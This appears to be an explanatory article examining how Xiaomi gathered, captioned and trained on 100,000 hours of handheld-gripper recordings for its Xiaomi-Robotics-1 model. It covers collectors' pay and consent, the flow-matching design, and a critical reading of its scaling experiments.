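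Mifeng's staff advertised pay of 45 yuan an hour for members of the public. When 易 tried the platform in October, the base rate was 20 yuan per usable hour. A daily bonus added 0, 20, 23 or 25 yuan an hour depending on how many usable hours a person had recorded that day, so only the top bonus brought pay to 45. About 30 minutes of wiping tables and similar chores produced a little over 20 accepted minutes and earned less than 10 yuan. Users also had to rent the device, for 19 yuan a day during a promotion and about 39 otherwise. Someone who recorded three usable hours at the base rate would earn 60 yuan and keep about 21 after paying the full rent.

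Yao gave 张 four tests for valid data:

1. The person is doing something meaningful.
2. The camera keeps a stable frame rate.
3. It is possible to verify the accuracy of the recorded positions.
4. The recordings come from a varied range of scenes.

A reviewer can apply the first three to a single clip, but variety depends on the whole collection, so a good video of someone folding a towel may add nothing if the supplier already has thousands like it. Yuan Yuguang, the founder of the American supplier Maxinsights, uses similar criteria in 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights* ("A conversation with Maxinsights"). He asks for accurate tracking, accurate labels and useful activity, and would reject footage of people scratching themselves or playing with their phones. His interviewer had heard from researchers at robot companies that some suppliers' large datasets were too poor to use.

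Orders have grown quickly. Yao says in 彭 (2026), *机器人，吃不了“粗粮”* ("Robots can't live on coarse grain"), that the largest customers now want 50,000 to 100,000 hours a week. If so, they order as much as Xiaomi's entire pre-training corpus every week or two. Yao sells data and has reason to overstate demand, but Yuan gives figures of similar size, up to 450,000 hours a month from about 4,000 collectors. Each collector would have to record about 112 hours a month, or four and a half hours a day for 25 working days, which is high but possible with a light head camera.

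UMI suppliers appear to be smaller. Lumos, a Chinese start-up, planned to place 10,000 of its backpack-mounted FastUMI Pro devices in homes, factories, hotels, restaurants, shopping malls and offices during 2026, according to KrASIA's *This company has built a backpack-style system for robotics data collection*. If each device recorded three usable hours a day, they could collect 100,000 hours in under four days, provided Lumos found people and places for all of them. The supply of devices is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. These plans and sales claims cannot confirm Xiaomi's total, but they make 100,000 hours credible for a company with Xiaomi's money.

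### How pay by the usable hour shapes the data

Li Yonglu describes a conflict between the people who collect data and the people who train models. Finding a new location takes time and money, so once a collection team has one, it wants to record as many saleable hours there as possible. The model team would rather have new tasks, movements and places. Paying by the usable hour encourages collectors to keep recording in the same place unless the contract also limits repetition.

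The same applies to individual workers. Xiao Ran chooses suitable tasks from a list and needs three to four hours of usable recordings a day. Making a bed takes about three minutes, so 50 repetitions provide most of that. This gives workers like Xiao little reason to try an awkward task that might fail review. Yao complained in September that the market was already flooded with recordings of people folding clothes, while customers needed rarer skills such as repairing pipes or cars.

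Rules against repetition help only if reviewers enforce them well. Xiao Sun noticed that some colleagues' careless movements passed review and that it was possible to slack off. Figure, an American robot maker that pays the public for videos through its Index app, screens for cheating, measures how similar videos are, removes near-duplicates and then adjusts the mix of tasks. Ant Lingbo, a robotics company in the Ant Group, largely stopped buying ready-made datasets in early 2025 and now specifies what its suppliers should record. *不再盲采* (2026) ("No more blind collecting") presents SteerUMI, a system that directs collectors to whatever the model is currently bad at.

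Paying by time also gives collectors no reason to work quickly, and models copy the pace of their demonstrators. Huang Yongtao, Ant Lingbo's chief data scientist, said some collectors moved slowly and hesitated in a parcel-grasping task. The trained model hesitated too, and stopped with its arm half extended. The team fixed this by having its fastest collector record a few hundred new demonstrations. Zheng Zheng, who teleoperates robots in Beijing, sometimes closes the gripper on nothing out of habit, and later saw a trained robot's gripper twitch in the same way. These are anecdotes from small training runs. As with tracking errors, a large corpus would probably dilute one person's habit, but not a habit that the pay system encourages in everyone.

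Review rules keep some behaviour out of the data altogether. The Beijing firm told its collectors to move slowly, because fast movements blurred the video, and forbade them to shake out towels or quilts, because its equipment did not track the forearm. Xiao Sun had to start again after dropping a garment. If other companies also make collectors start again after a mistake, their datasets will contain few examples of people recovering from one, which a robot in a real home will often need to do.

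Data described as coming from homes may also have been collected elsewhere. Li Zhe expected to work at home but instead reported to a factory building that the company had divided into small mock rooms. The Beijing reporter worked in a rented guesthouse. Captions in Xinhua's *走近数据采集师* (2026), a photo report from Guiyang, place collectors in "home settings", which could mean a staged room or somebody's flat. Xiaomi's description of its UMI corpus is similarly unclear, mentioning only "household" scenarios. A model would probably learn less about unfamiliar homes from a hundred mock kitchens in one building than from a hundred real ones.

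### Consent in homes and workplaces

Recording in real homes solves that problem but can capture people who haven't agreed to be filmed. *谁在赚机器人的「学费」？* ("Who is earning the robots' tuition fees?"; 降噪NoNoise, 2026) describes a mother in Shandong who films her cooking and cleaning with a phone for six hours a day and earns 120 yuan. Her agreement to sell footage of her own hands doesn't settle whether her teenage son has agreed to appear in the background.

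The Beijing firm treated any recording that showed a face as invalid. That gives collectors a financial reason to keep other people out of view, although someone at the company may still see the footage before rejecting it. Mifeng describes a fuller set of protections in 王 (2026), *让普通人给机器人喂数据* ("Getting ordinary people to feed robots data"): software that detects sensitive content, masking of faces and personal information, identity checks, electronic contracts and stored records of consent. 王 doubts whether these can handle the variety of places where the public will record. The company's description does not cover how it obtains consent from people who live or work where someone else is recording.

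When recording happens at work, it is unclear how freely workers consent. 易 describes a seamstress whose factory handed out head cameras and offered an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing them during normal work. Soon almost everyone wore one, and many did not much mind where the videos went. 易 doubts that the seamstress would ever learn which company trained on hers. Several layers of subcontractors may stand between a worker and the company that trains the model, which makes it hard for the worker to withdraw consent later and for the company to check what the worker agreed to.

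## How the recordings were labelled and adapted to robots

Reviewed recordings contain video and movement data but no text. A VLA model needs all three, so Xiaomi had to add descriptions to more than 100,000 hours of video before using it. It then had to adapt a model of how people move handheld grippers to control robots on request. The technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, explains both steps in some detail.

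### Cutting and captioning the video

People normally label robot data by marking where each task in a recording begins and ends, then writing an instruction for each one. Xiaomi automated both steps. Its software cut every trajectory into clips of equal length, regardless of what was happening in them. Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, then wrote a state-transition description of how the grippers and the objects they handled changed during each clip.

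Labelling the recordings meant describing them in words, since the grippers had already recorded the movements as numbers. Orca, a model from the Chinese research institute BAAI, learns from 125,000 hours of video that lacks a different kind of label, a record of the movements, which captioning cannot supply. The Decoder contrasts Orca's use of unlabelled video with Xiaomi's automatic labelling, but the missing labels are not the kind that Xiaomi added.

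Cutting video runs on ordinary processors, while a captioning model like Qwen3.5-27B runs on graphics processors. Xiaomi ran the two jobs at the same time so that the graphics processors wouldn't sit idle during each cut. In this producer–consumer arrangement, the producers cut clips and placed them in working memory, which avoided writing millions of small files to disk. The consumers sent the clips off for captioning, with hundreds of requests in progress at once.

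Xiaomi labelled the whole corpus this way in about two weeks (336 hours), or roughly 300 hours of video per hour. The number of captions depends on the length of the clips, which Xiaomi does not give. If the clips were ten seconds long, there would be 36 million captions, or 15 for an average episode, written at about 30 a second. With 300 requests in progress, the system could keep up that rate even if each caption took ten seconds. The next table gives the figures for other clip lengths. Its last column shows how often a cut would fall in the middle of a six-second action, such as moving a cup to a shelf, if the cuts fall at random.

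| Assumed clip length | Captions for 100,000 hours | Captions per second | Six-second actions split by a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 72 million | 60 | 100% |
| 10 s | 36 million | 30 | 60% |
| 20 s | 18 million | 15 | 30% |
| 30 s | 12 million | 10 | 20% |

On the project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Xiaomi calls manual labelling infeasible at this scale. It would certainly have been slow, since just watching 100,000 hours of video at normal speed would take 1,250 people ten eight-hour days. It is less clear that the cost would have been prohibitive. At Li Yonglu's figure of 40 to 50 yuan for processing an hour of video, the whole corpus would cost 4 to 5 million yuan, about as much as the collectors' wages in the earlier calculation. Xiaomi does not say how many graphics processors it used, so outsiders cannot compare this with the cost of the automatic method. The automatic method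 is also fast enough for Xiaomi to relabel everything in a couple of weeks when a better captioning model appears.

### Descriptions of change and ordinary instructions

The table paraphrases one of the printed instructions from Xiaomi's hand-annotated UMI data, about a blue and white box next to a sink. It also includes two invented state-transition descriptions to show how the same action might be labelled if the recording were cut partway through.

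| Label | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction for the whole action | With the right hand, move the blue and white box from beside the sink to the right of the green box. |
| Description of the first clip | The right gripper closes on the blue and white box and lifts it off the counter. The left gripper stays still. |
| Description of the second clip | The box moves across the sink and comes to rest beside the green box. The right gripper opens. |

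The instruction would be a poor label for either clip, because neither contains the whole action. A description of how the scene changed works for any clip, because every clip has a beginning and an end to compare, so Xiaomi's software could cut the recordings without knowing what the person was doing. According to 凤凰网科技, the model receives the current picture and the description during training, and has to predict movements that take the scene from one state toward the other.

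This method can't teach aims that take longer than a clip to achieve, because each description covers only a short clip. The first description, for example, doesn't mention where the box is going, so it teaches the model how to lift a box but not how to lift it in preparation for moving it to the green box. Longer clips would help, but they contain more separate actions, and if a caption leaves one out, the model trains on a movement that the caption doesn't describe.

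Some actions also cause little visible change. In another of Xiaomi's examples, a person wipes a white shoe. The shoe stays in the same place and perhaps gets a little cleaner, so you can learn almost nothing about the wiping by comparing the states before and after. The same is true of stirring a pot or checking that a lid is tight. Qwen3.5-27B may well have described such motions anyway, since it received the clip and was asked about the grippers as well as the objects. But it would then have had to recognize the action, which is harder than noticing that a box has moved.

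### How accurate are the captions?

Xiaomi describes the captions as "precise and sufficient semantic supervision". In *10万小时训出“开箱即用”机器人基座模型，小米国内率先验证具身智能Scaling Law*, a launch-day article for the Chinese technology site IT168, 辛 (2026) also calls the labelling "high-quality" and reports that Xiaomi completed it in under two weeks. But the revised technical report of 22 July 2026 has no error rate for the captions, no audit of a sample, and no comparison with descriptions written by people. Xiaomi also did not train a model on a different kind of label to see whether state-transition descriptions work better.

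Auditing a sample of the captions would have taken little time, since a thousand ten-second clips last less than three hours in total. If reviewers found errors in a tenth of them, the true rate would probably lie between 8 and 12 percent. The earlier *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* report describes a cross-check between three separate detection systems for part of its image-and-text data, the samples that teach a model to locate objects in a picture. The new report does not mention a similar check on the captions.

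A wrong caption doesn't change the recorded movement, so Xiaomi-Robotics-1 still learns how a hand approaches a box, even if the caption has "book" instead of "box". If 10 percent of captions had random errors like this, the model would still learn the link between words and movements, but less strongly. Consistent errors are worse than random ones, as they are in tracking. If Qwen3.5-27B often confused the left and right grippers when they crossed, for example, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would learn the same mistake, though the hand-annotated instructions in post-training might correct it.

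The robot trials are indirect evidence that the captions were at least usable, because models pre-trained on them did much better than a model without pre-training. The trials can't show how much of that gain came from the captions themselves. Outsiders can't easily find out either, because the 5 August release starts at post-training, and TechNode lists no labelling software among the release's contents.

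### Joining a vision-language model to a movement generator

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 combines Qwen3-VL, an existing vision-language model that processes the camera images and text, with a smaller diffusion transformer that generates the movements. Both are transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and they have the same number of layers. As Qwen3-VL processes its input, each layer stores intermediate results for every piece of image and text. The diffusion transformer uses these results, together with the robot's own state, to generate the movements.

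Xiaomi built three sizes of the model, with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the 5.1-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL has 4.4 billion and the generator about 0.6 billion. The generator is small so that it runs quickly, because it runs several times for each chunk of movements.

It has to run several times because it works by flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into a movement in small steps. It starts with random numbers because people do the same thing in different ways. Suppose half the collectors move the box around the left side of the tap and half around the right. A network trained to make one prediction with the smallest average squared error will predict a path between the two and hit the tap. With flow matching, the network can produce the left path from some random numbers and the right path from others.

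In training, software takes the recorded chunk of movements $A$ and a set of random numbers $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes them:

$$\tilde{A}^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the recorded movement. The generator receives the mixture, the value of $\tau$, the images $I_t$, the text $\ell_t$ and the robot's state $q_t$. It has to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, which for this kind of mixture is $u = A - \epsilon$. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the squared difference:

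$$L_{\text{Flow}} = \left\lVert v_\theta(I_t, \ell_t, q_t, \tilde{A}^{\tau}, \tau) - u \right\rVert_2^2$$

where $v_\theta$ is the generator's prediction. A single number is enough to show how this works. If the recorded value is 10 and the random number is −2, the direction is 12. At $\tau = 0.25$, the mixture is $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times (-2) = 1$, and the generator should answer 12. When the finished model controls a robot, it has no recorded value to look at. It starts from a random number and takes five steps, each a fifth of the predicted direction. With perfect predictions from −2, it would pass through 0.4, 2.8, 5.2 and 7.6 and arrive at 10.

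Xiaomi chose values of $\tau$ that average about 0.4, so the generator trains more on noisy mixtures, where most of the answer has to come from the pictures and text. The generator trains on four values of $\tau$ for every sample, because Qwen3-VL takes far more compute to run and its results can be reused for all four.

### A second set of predictions, used in training

Xiaomi also trains Qwen3-VL itself to predict movements, using a method called Choice Policies. Qwen3-VL puts out $K$ candidate chunks, each with a score that estimates how far it is from the recorded one. Training corrects only the closest candidate, which leaves the others free to represent different ways of doing the task, such as going around the other side of the tap. The loss is

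$$L_{\text{Regression}} = \lVert \hat{A}^{*} - A \rVert_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat{s}_k - s_k)^2, \qquad s_k = \lVert \hat{A}^{k} - A \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{A}^{*}$ is the closest candidate, $\hat{s}_k$ is the score that Qwen3-VL gives candidate $k$, and $s_k$ is that candidate's actual distance from the recorded movement (the sum of the absolute differences).

The extra predictions are meant to make Qwen3-VL pick up details that matter for movement, such as the edge of a drawer handle, which a model trained to answer questions about pictures might miss. Xiaomi reports that they speed up training, but that performance fell when the generator had access to them. Xiaomi hypothesizes that the generator copied the predictions instead of using the images and text, so Xiaomi blocked that access. It gives no figures for either effect.

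Xiaomi trained the vision-language part and the generator of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 together. For Xiaomi-Robotics-0, it had trained the vision-language part first, then frozen it and trained the generator from scratch.

The image-and-text samples that Xiaomi mixed in to protect Qwen3-VL's older knowledge, one for every nine UMI samples, cover locating objects, answering questions about pictures, writing captions and planning tasks. On these samples, Qwen3-VL does what it did in its original training and predicts the next word. The complete loss is

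$$L = L_{\text{Flow}} + L_{\text{Regression}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{NTP}}$$

where $L_{\text{NTP}}$ is the loss for next-word prediction. The share of image-and-text samples is now one in ten, down from one in seven for the previous model. Xiaomi tested that model on several image-and-text benchmarks and found that it had kept up with the vision-language model it was built on. It has not published the same test for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, so how well the smaller share protects the older knowledge is unknown.

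### Movements relative to the gripper

Learning from handheld grippers is useful for robots only if the numbers mean the same thing on both. Like Chi and colleagues, Xiaomi expresses each movement relative to the current end-effector pose:

$$a_{t+i} = (T_t)^{-1}\,\hat{T}_{t+i}$$

The matrix $T_t$ gives the gripper's current position and orientation relative to the robot's base, and $\hat{T}_{t+i}$ gives the pose it should reach $i$ steps later. Multiplying by the inverse of $T_t$ expresses that target relative to the gripper's current pose.

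A handheld gripper has no base, but the relative pose is the same whatever fixed point the poses are measured from. Changing that point multiplies both matrices on the left by the same $G$, which cancels: $(G\,T_t)^{-1}(G\,\hat{T}_{t+i}) = T_t^{-1}\hat{T}_{t+i}$. The next table shows this with invented numbers for a person in a kitchen and a robot elsewhere, each moving a gripper without turning it.

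| | Position now: forward, left, up (cm) | Gripper faces | Target position (cm) | Movement from the gripper's point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, measured from a corner of the kitchen | 120, −60, 95 | Forward | 130, −55, 95 | 10 cm ahead, 5 cm left |
| Robot, measured from its base | 40, 20, 30 | 90° to the left | 35, 30, 30 | 10 cm ahead, 5 cm left |

The positions have nothing in common, but the model receives the same movement in both cases.

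This also requires "ahead" to mean the same thing for every gripper, but manufacturers define the axes differently. If one device measures the direction the fingers point along the first axis and another measures it along the third, moving 10 centimetres ahead is recorded as (10, 0, 0) on the first device and (0, 0, 10) on the second. For both stages of training, Xiaomi rotated the axes in all its UMI and robot data to a common convention.

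These steps match the directions and distances of movements but leave other differences between a human hand and a robot arm. An arm may be unable to reach a pose that a person reached easily. The HandUMI team dropped 12 percent of its attempts for this reason, which it could do because it knew which arm it would use. Xiaomi's UMI corpus is meant for many robots, so it can't be filtered the same way, and the model has to learn a robot's limits in later training. The camera images may also differ between the recording device and the robot. Chi and colleagues put the same fingers and camera on the robot as on the handheld gripper. Xiaomi does not say whether its robots match its recording devices so closely.

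### Parts that a handheld gripper doesn't have

Xiaomi's mobile robots also have wheels and a waist, so their data include the velocity of the base and the change in the waist's position, which UMI recordings don't contain. Other robots have only one arm. Xiaomi uses the same long list format for every body, with a place for each possible part, and masks the places that don't apply. The values the model puts in masked places don't affect the loss.

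Because the gaps are masked, the model learns nothing about the base from the 100,000 hours of recordings. It learns to drive and bend only from robot data. Filling the gaps with zeros would have been simpler, but the model would then have learned that the base never moves.

People walk while they record, which creates a problem that Xiaomi doesn't discuss. When a person carries a cushion two metres across a room, the recording shows the gripper travelling two metres, but a robot has to make most of that trip on its wheels. The same action therefore appears as a long arm movement in the handheld data and mostly as a base velocity in the robot data. Each chunk of movements probably covers only a short part of the walk, which reduces the mismatch, but post-training still has to teach the robot when to drive and when to reach.

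### The two alignments in post-training

After pre-training, the model could predict how a handheld gripper would move, given a description of what was about to change. Xiaomi wanted it to move a robot, given a command. Xiaomi calls the switch from gripper to robot "embodiment alignment" and the switch from descriptions to commands "instruction alignment", and 辛 calls the pair "double alignment". Xiaomi made both switches in the same stage, using the pre-training loss on different data.

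| Data | Body | Wording | Who cut the recordings | Who wrote the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training UMI corpus | Handheld gripper | Description of change | Software | Qwen3.5-27B |
| Hand-annotated UMI data | Handheld gripper | Instruction | People | People |
| Xiaomi's own robot data | Robot | Instruction | People | Qwen3.5 |

People helped label all the data that Xiaomi collected for this stage. For its 7,200 hours of robot recordings, they marked where each task began and ended, and Qwen3.5 only put the task into words. Xiaomi evidently considered equal-length clips good enough for learning how things move but not for learning to follow instructions. An instruction such as "tidy the sofa" fits a clip only if the clip starts when the task starts and ends when it ends.

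The hand-annotated UMI data change the wording but keep the same device, so the model can learn what a command is without also having to adapt to a new body. The robot data change both the wording and the device. This design is sensible, but Xiaomi did not train a version without the hand-annotated UMI data, so it did not measure how much they help.

Handheld recordings made up 90 percent of the samples in pre-training but only 5 percent in post-training, when they came from hand-annotated UMI data. Xiaomi's own robot data made up 85 percent of the post-training samples, and open robot datasets and image-and-text data made up 5 percent each. The image-and-text share was half what it had been in pre-training. This change helps the model fit Xiaomi's robots, but the model may lose some of the variety it learned from the handheld data. The remaining UMI samples may limit that loss.

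### Moving while the model computes

A robot also has to keep moving while the model computes the next chunk of movements. With *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, the robot carries out the rest of the current chunk during that time. That model has 4.7 billion parameters and needed 80 milliseconds per chunk on a consumer graphics card, long enough for the robot to make two or three movements at 30 a second. If the new chunk didn't account for those movements, the arm would jerk when it switched chunks. Xiaomi therefore adopted a method others had developed, called training-time real-time chunking, in which the generator receives the movements the robot is already committed to and continues from there.

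As with Choice Policies, the generator learned a shortcut. Successive movements are similar, so it could do fairly well by extending the ones it was given, without using the camera images. To counter this, Xiaomi let only the first few new movements refer to the committed ones, so the later ones have to rely on the images and text. Xiaomi used the same procedure to fine-tune Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on new tasks such as loading laundry. The model can't learn this procedure from the handheld recordings, because a person holding a gripper doesn't have to wait for a computer.

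### Could handheld data be enough?

Every Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model that controlled a real robot had first been post-trained on robot data. Xiaomi tested the purely pre-trained models only on predicting the movements of handheld grippers. The handheld data therefore has a more limited role in Xiaomi's method than the project page suggests when it concludes that handheld pre-training "breaks the robot data bottleneck".

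Chi and colleagues trained models only on handheld recordings and then ran them on robots. The robots stood in one place, their fingers and cameras matched those of the handheld gripper, and each model performed one task. Handheld data may therefore be enough for a fixed arm with the same gripper. It would not be enough for a robot on wheels, because Xiaomi's masking would leave the model with no training in moving its base.

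A model that skipped pre-training succeeded in 26 percent of Xiaomi's trials in unfamiliar places, compared with 75 percent after pre-training on 20,000 hours of handheld data. It is unclear how much robot data the method needs. Xiaomi used an unspecified part of its 7,200 hours of robot data in those trials and kept the post-training procedure the same while it varied the handheld data. If a few hundred hours of robot data gave nearly the same result, the case for handheld grippers would be far stronger, because other laboratories could afford to record that much.

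## What Xiaomi's scaling experiments measured

The success rates of 26 and 75 percent come from controlled experiments in which Xiaomi varied the amount of handheld data and, separately, the size of the model. None of these experiments used more than about 20,000 hours of UMI recordings, a fifth of the corpus. The technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, gives a limited compute budget as the reason. Xiaomi needed six training runs for its comparisons, and each would have taken five times as long on the full corpus with the same number of passes through the data.

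Xiaomi's scaling experiments used 2,500 to 20,000 hours of data, but Xiaomi presents the results on the *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* project page without mentioning this limit. 三北 gives the correct range but credits the gains to the full 100,000 hours. Xiaomi has not published a comparison showing how much the other 80,000 hours added.

### Prediction errors with 2,500 to 20,000 hours

The first experiment didn't involve a robot. Xiaomi trained the 5.1-billion-parameter model on 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 percent of the 20,000 hours. It then gave each version images and descriptions from recordings it had kept out of training, and compared the predicted movements with the recorded ones. The score is the mean squared error, which Xiaomi calls the validation action error:

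$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{a}_i - a_i)^2$$

where $a_i$ is one of the $n$ numbers that describe the recorded movement and $\hat{a}_i$ is the model's prediction of it. Lower is better, and because of the squaring, a miss of two centimetres counts four times as much as a miss of one.

The error was lower with more data. The amount of data also affected how the error changed during training.

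| Handheld data | Share of the 20,000 hours | Error on held-out recordings during training |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 hours | 12.5% | Fell, then rose; Xiaomi stopped the run early |
| 5,000 hours | 25% | Fell, then rose; Xiaomi stopped the run early |
| 10,000 hours | 50% | Fell throughout |
| 20,000 hours | 100% | Fell throughout, and more steeply |

The rise in the first two runs is a sign of overfitting. A network with billions of parameters can memorize accidental details of a small dataset, such as which shelf a family keeps its cups on. Its predictions for the training recordings then keep improving while its predictions for new recordings get worse. This is more likely with a small dataset because the model trains on each recording more often. In the same number of training steps, it goes through 2,500 hours of data eight times as often as 20,000 hours.

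With 5,000 hours or less, a shortage of data limited the model, since more training made it worse and more data made it better. In the two larger runs, errors fell throughout training, so the models were apparently still learning from the recordings they had and would probably have improved with longer training. At 20,000 hours, the limit seems to have been training time rather than the amount of useful data.

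### What the error leaves out

A model can have a lower validation action error and still move worse, because the error compares each prediction with what one person happened to do. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that people are moving a box around a tap, and half of them pass 5 centimetres to its left and half 5 centimetres to its right. A model that has learned both paths and picks one at random will match the recorded side half the time, for a squared error of 0, and be 10 centimetres off the other half, for a squared error of 100. Its average is 50. A model that always steers straight into the tap is 5 centimetres off every time, so its average is only 25.

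Such cases are probably a small part of the data, since many movements have only one sensible path. But because of them, even a perfect model would have some error, and small differences between good models are hard to interpret.

Xiaomi does not say where the held-out recordings came from. If they came from the same kitchens as the training data, the test measured how well the model predicts new movements in familiar rooms. Predicting movements in kitchens that were not in the training data would be a harder test, and closer to what a household robot has to do.

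### Three sizes of model

In the second experiment, Xiaomi trained all three model sizes on the same 20,000 hours and scored them on the same held-out recordings.

| Name | Layers | Vision-language model | Movement generator | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 28 | 2.1 billion | 0.47 billion | 2.6 billion |
| 5B | 36 | 4.4 billion | 0.60 billion | 5.1 billion |
| 10B | 36 | 8.8 billion | 1.5 billion | 10.5 billion |

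Larger models made smaller errors, but error varied less with model size than across the four amounts of data. Xiaomi reasons that if the models had been too small for the data, a larger one should have done much better. Since it did only a little better, Xiaomi suggests that a model with a few billion parameters may already be large enough for 20,000 hours of data, "making data volume the primary bottleneck for further generalization". Xiaomi still considers larger models valuable, but concludes that collecting large and varied datasets should come first.

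### Does this show that data is the bottleneck?

In its two scaling experiments, Xiaomi increased the data eightfold but the number of parameters only about fourfold. The wider range will usually produce a wider spread of results, even if both factors matter equally.

To correct for this, one would need a formula. Researchers who study language models often fit one like this:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

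Here $L$ is the error, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of data. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly these two terms shrink. If both exponents were 0.3, for example, eight times the data would cut the third term by 46 percent, while four times the parameters would cut the second by 34 percent. If the two terms started out equal, data would look more important only because Xiaomi varied it more.

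Once the formula is fitted, comparing its second and third terms shows whether a larger model or more data would reduce the error more. Xiaomi did not fit such a formula. According to 辛, one of Xiaomi's aims was to find out whether robot models follow a scaling law, which he explains as predictable improvement with more data and larger models. The experiments do show improvement, but "predictable" normally means that a formula fitted to small runs correctly predicts the results of a larger one, and Xiaomi reports no such test.

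The low end of each range also affects the comparison between data and model size. Two of the four datasets were small enough to cause overfitting, which widened the gaps between the data runs, but none of the models was comparably small. An eightfold range of model sizes ending at 10.5 billion parameters would have started at 1.3 billion, and a model that small might have done much worse than the rest.

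Xiaomi also never varied data and model size together. It trained the 5B model on all four amounts of data but the other two sizes only on the full 20,000 hours, which covers six of the 12 possible combinations. The 10B model might need 40,000 hours before its extra capacity improves results. In that case, data would be limiting its performance, as Xiaomi believes, but model size would matter more as the corpus grew. Training the other six combinations would help show whether that is happening.

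Even if model size hardly mattered, the limit could be something other than the amount of data. Wrong captions, tracking errors and too little training time can all keep the model's error high, and a larger model fixes none of them.

### More hours or more places?

Xiaomi concludes that robot developers need larger and more varied datasets, but its experiments can't separate the effect of size from that of variety. Xiaomi does not explain in the technical report how it chose the 12.5, 25 and 50 percent subsets.

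Suppose the 20,000 hours were spread evenly over all 1,700 scenarios, which gives about 12 hours each. Xiaomi could have made the smallest subset in either of two ways:

| How Xiaomi might have drawn 2,500 hours | Scenarios left | Hours per scenario | What going back to 20,000 hours would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes at random from everywhere | nearly all 1,700 | 1.5 | More recordings of the same places |
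| Whole scenarios at random | about 210 | 12 | About 1,500 new places |

Drawing episodes at random is the simplest method, so perhaps the likelier one. The result would then be quite surprising, because an hour and a half per scenario covers most of what a place looks like, yet more time in the same places would still have helped a great deal. If Xiaomi dropped whole scenarios instead, the gain could come mostly from the new places.

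Whether the gains come from more hours of recording or from new places affects how a company should spend its money. Li Yonglu's account of data collection suggests that it is cheaper to keep recording in one location than to find another. A company can do that if hours alone account for the gains, but if new places account for them, recording longer in the same kitchens would add hours without improving the robot much.

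### Trials in unfamiliar homes

In the third set of experiments, Xiaomi tested the models on robots. It gave the four versions of the 5B model from the first experiment the same post-training on robot data, then tested them on storing shoes, packing bags, organizing tables and tidying sofas. It also tested a fifth version, which started from the ordinary Qwen3-VL model without training on the handheld data. Xiaomi ran the same tests on the 2B and 10B models.

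Post-training covered these four tasks for all the models. The homes and the individual objects were new, and Xiaomi did no further training for any home. The trials therefore measured whether a robot that can do a task such as storing shoes in some homes can also do it in another, not whether it can do a task it was never trained on.

| Handheld data | Model | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
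| None | 5B | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 5B | 53% |
| 5,000 hours | 5B | between 53% and 69% |
| 10,000 hours | 5B | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 5B | 75% |
| 20,000 hours | 2B | 61% |
| 20,000 hours | 10B | 79% |

The success rate rose with every increase in data, but Xiaomi says the gains "gradually moderate". That allows a closer estimate of the success rate at 5,000 hours. The two doublings from 2,500 to 10,000 hours together added 16 points, and the last doubling added 6. If each doubling added less than the one before, the first added between 8 and 10 points, which puts the success rate at 5,000 hours between 61 and 63 percent.

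These results are better evidence than the prediction errors because they measure whether a robot completes a task, such as putting shoes away. In Xiaomi's trials, the models with lower prediction errors also did better on robots. This addresses the reasonable doubt that better predictions of how people move a handheld gripper might be of no use to a robot.

### The first 2,500 hours

The Decoder reports that the success rate rose from about 25 percent with no handheld data to about 75 percent as Xiaomi added training data. The first 2,500 hours of handheld data added 27 points, and the next 17,500 hours added 22.

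The model without handheld data also received less training in total. Its movement generator was untrained when post-training began, while the generators in the other versions had already completed a full training run, and Xiaomi used the same post-training procedure for all of them. Training that model for longer on the robot data might remove some of the 27-point gap, but Xiaomi did not test this. Longer training would probably not close the whole gap, because Xiaomi was already worried about overfitting to its robot data and used only a varied subset of it for that reason.

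Shoe storage improved the most. The model without handheld data failed at it completely, while the model with 20,000 hours succeeded in 75 percent of trials. Xiaomi finds that handheld data helps most with tasks that involve a lot of contact between objects, such as sliding a shoe into a narrow cabinet. If the overall rate is a plain average of the four tasks, the average success rate on the other three rose from about 35 to 75 percent.

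The models trained on the two smallest datasets, 2,500 and 5,000 hours, began to overfit. Xiaomi does not say whether it post-trained the versions with the lowest prediction error or the last ones it saved. If it used the last ones, the results for these two datasets are lower than they could have been, and the benefit of adding data looks larger than it is.

### Model size on real robots

On robots, model size made as much difference as data. The 5B model with 20,000 hours of data, which appears in both comparisons, had a 75 percent success rate. Halving its data lowered that to 69 percent, while halving its size lowered it to 61 percent. Across the whole range, three doublings of data added 22 points, or about 7 each, and two doublings of size added 18, or 9 each.

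The robot trials therefore don't support the claim that model size matters less than data, at least between 2.6 and 5.1 billion parameters. Xiaomi describes data and model size in these trials as "two complementary axes" for improving performance. The argument that data is the primary bottleneck is based only on the prediction errors.

The step from 5B to 10B seems to fit Xiaomi's argument better, since it added only 4 points. Almost all of that gain came from shoe storage, where the success rate rose from 75 to 92 percent. On sofa tidying, the larger model did slightly worse, at 77 percent against 80. The overall figures allow a gain of only about a point each on the other two tasks. The benefit of a larger model may well be levelling off on most of these tasks, but the benefit of more data was shrinking too.

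The models also differed in more than size. Each contains a different version of Qwen3-VL, which Alibaba had already trained on images and text. Larger versions are usually better at recognizing objects and following instructions even before any robot training. From 2B to 5B, the vision-language part doubled and gained eight layers, while the movement generator grew by less than a third. From 5B to 10B, the generator grew two and a half times. The 14-point gain from 2B to 5B might therefore come mostly from a better understanding of the scene. Xiaomi could test this by combining the larger vision-language model with the smaller generator.

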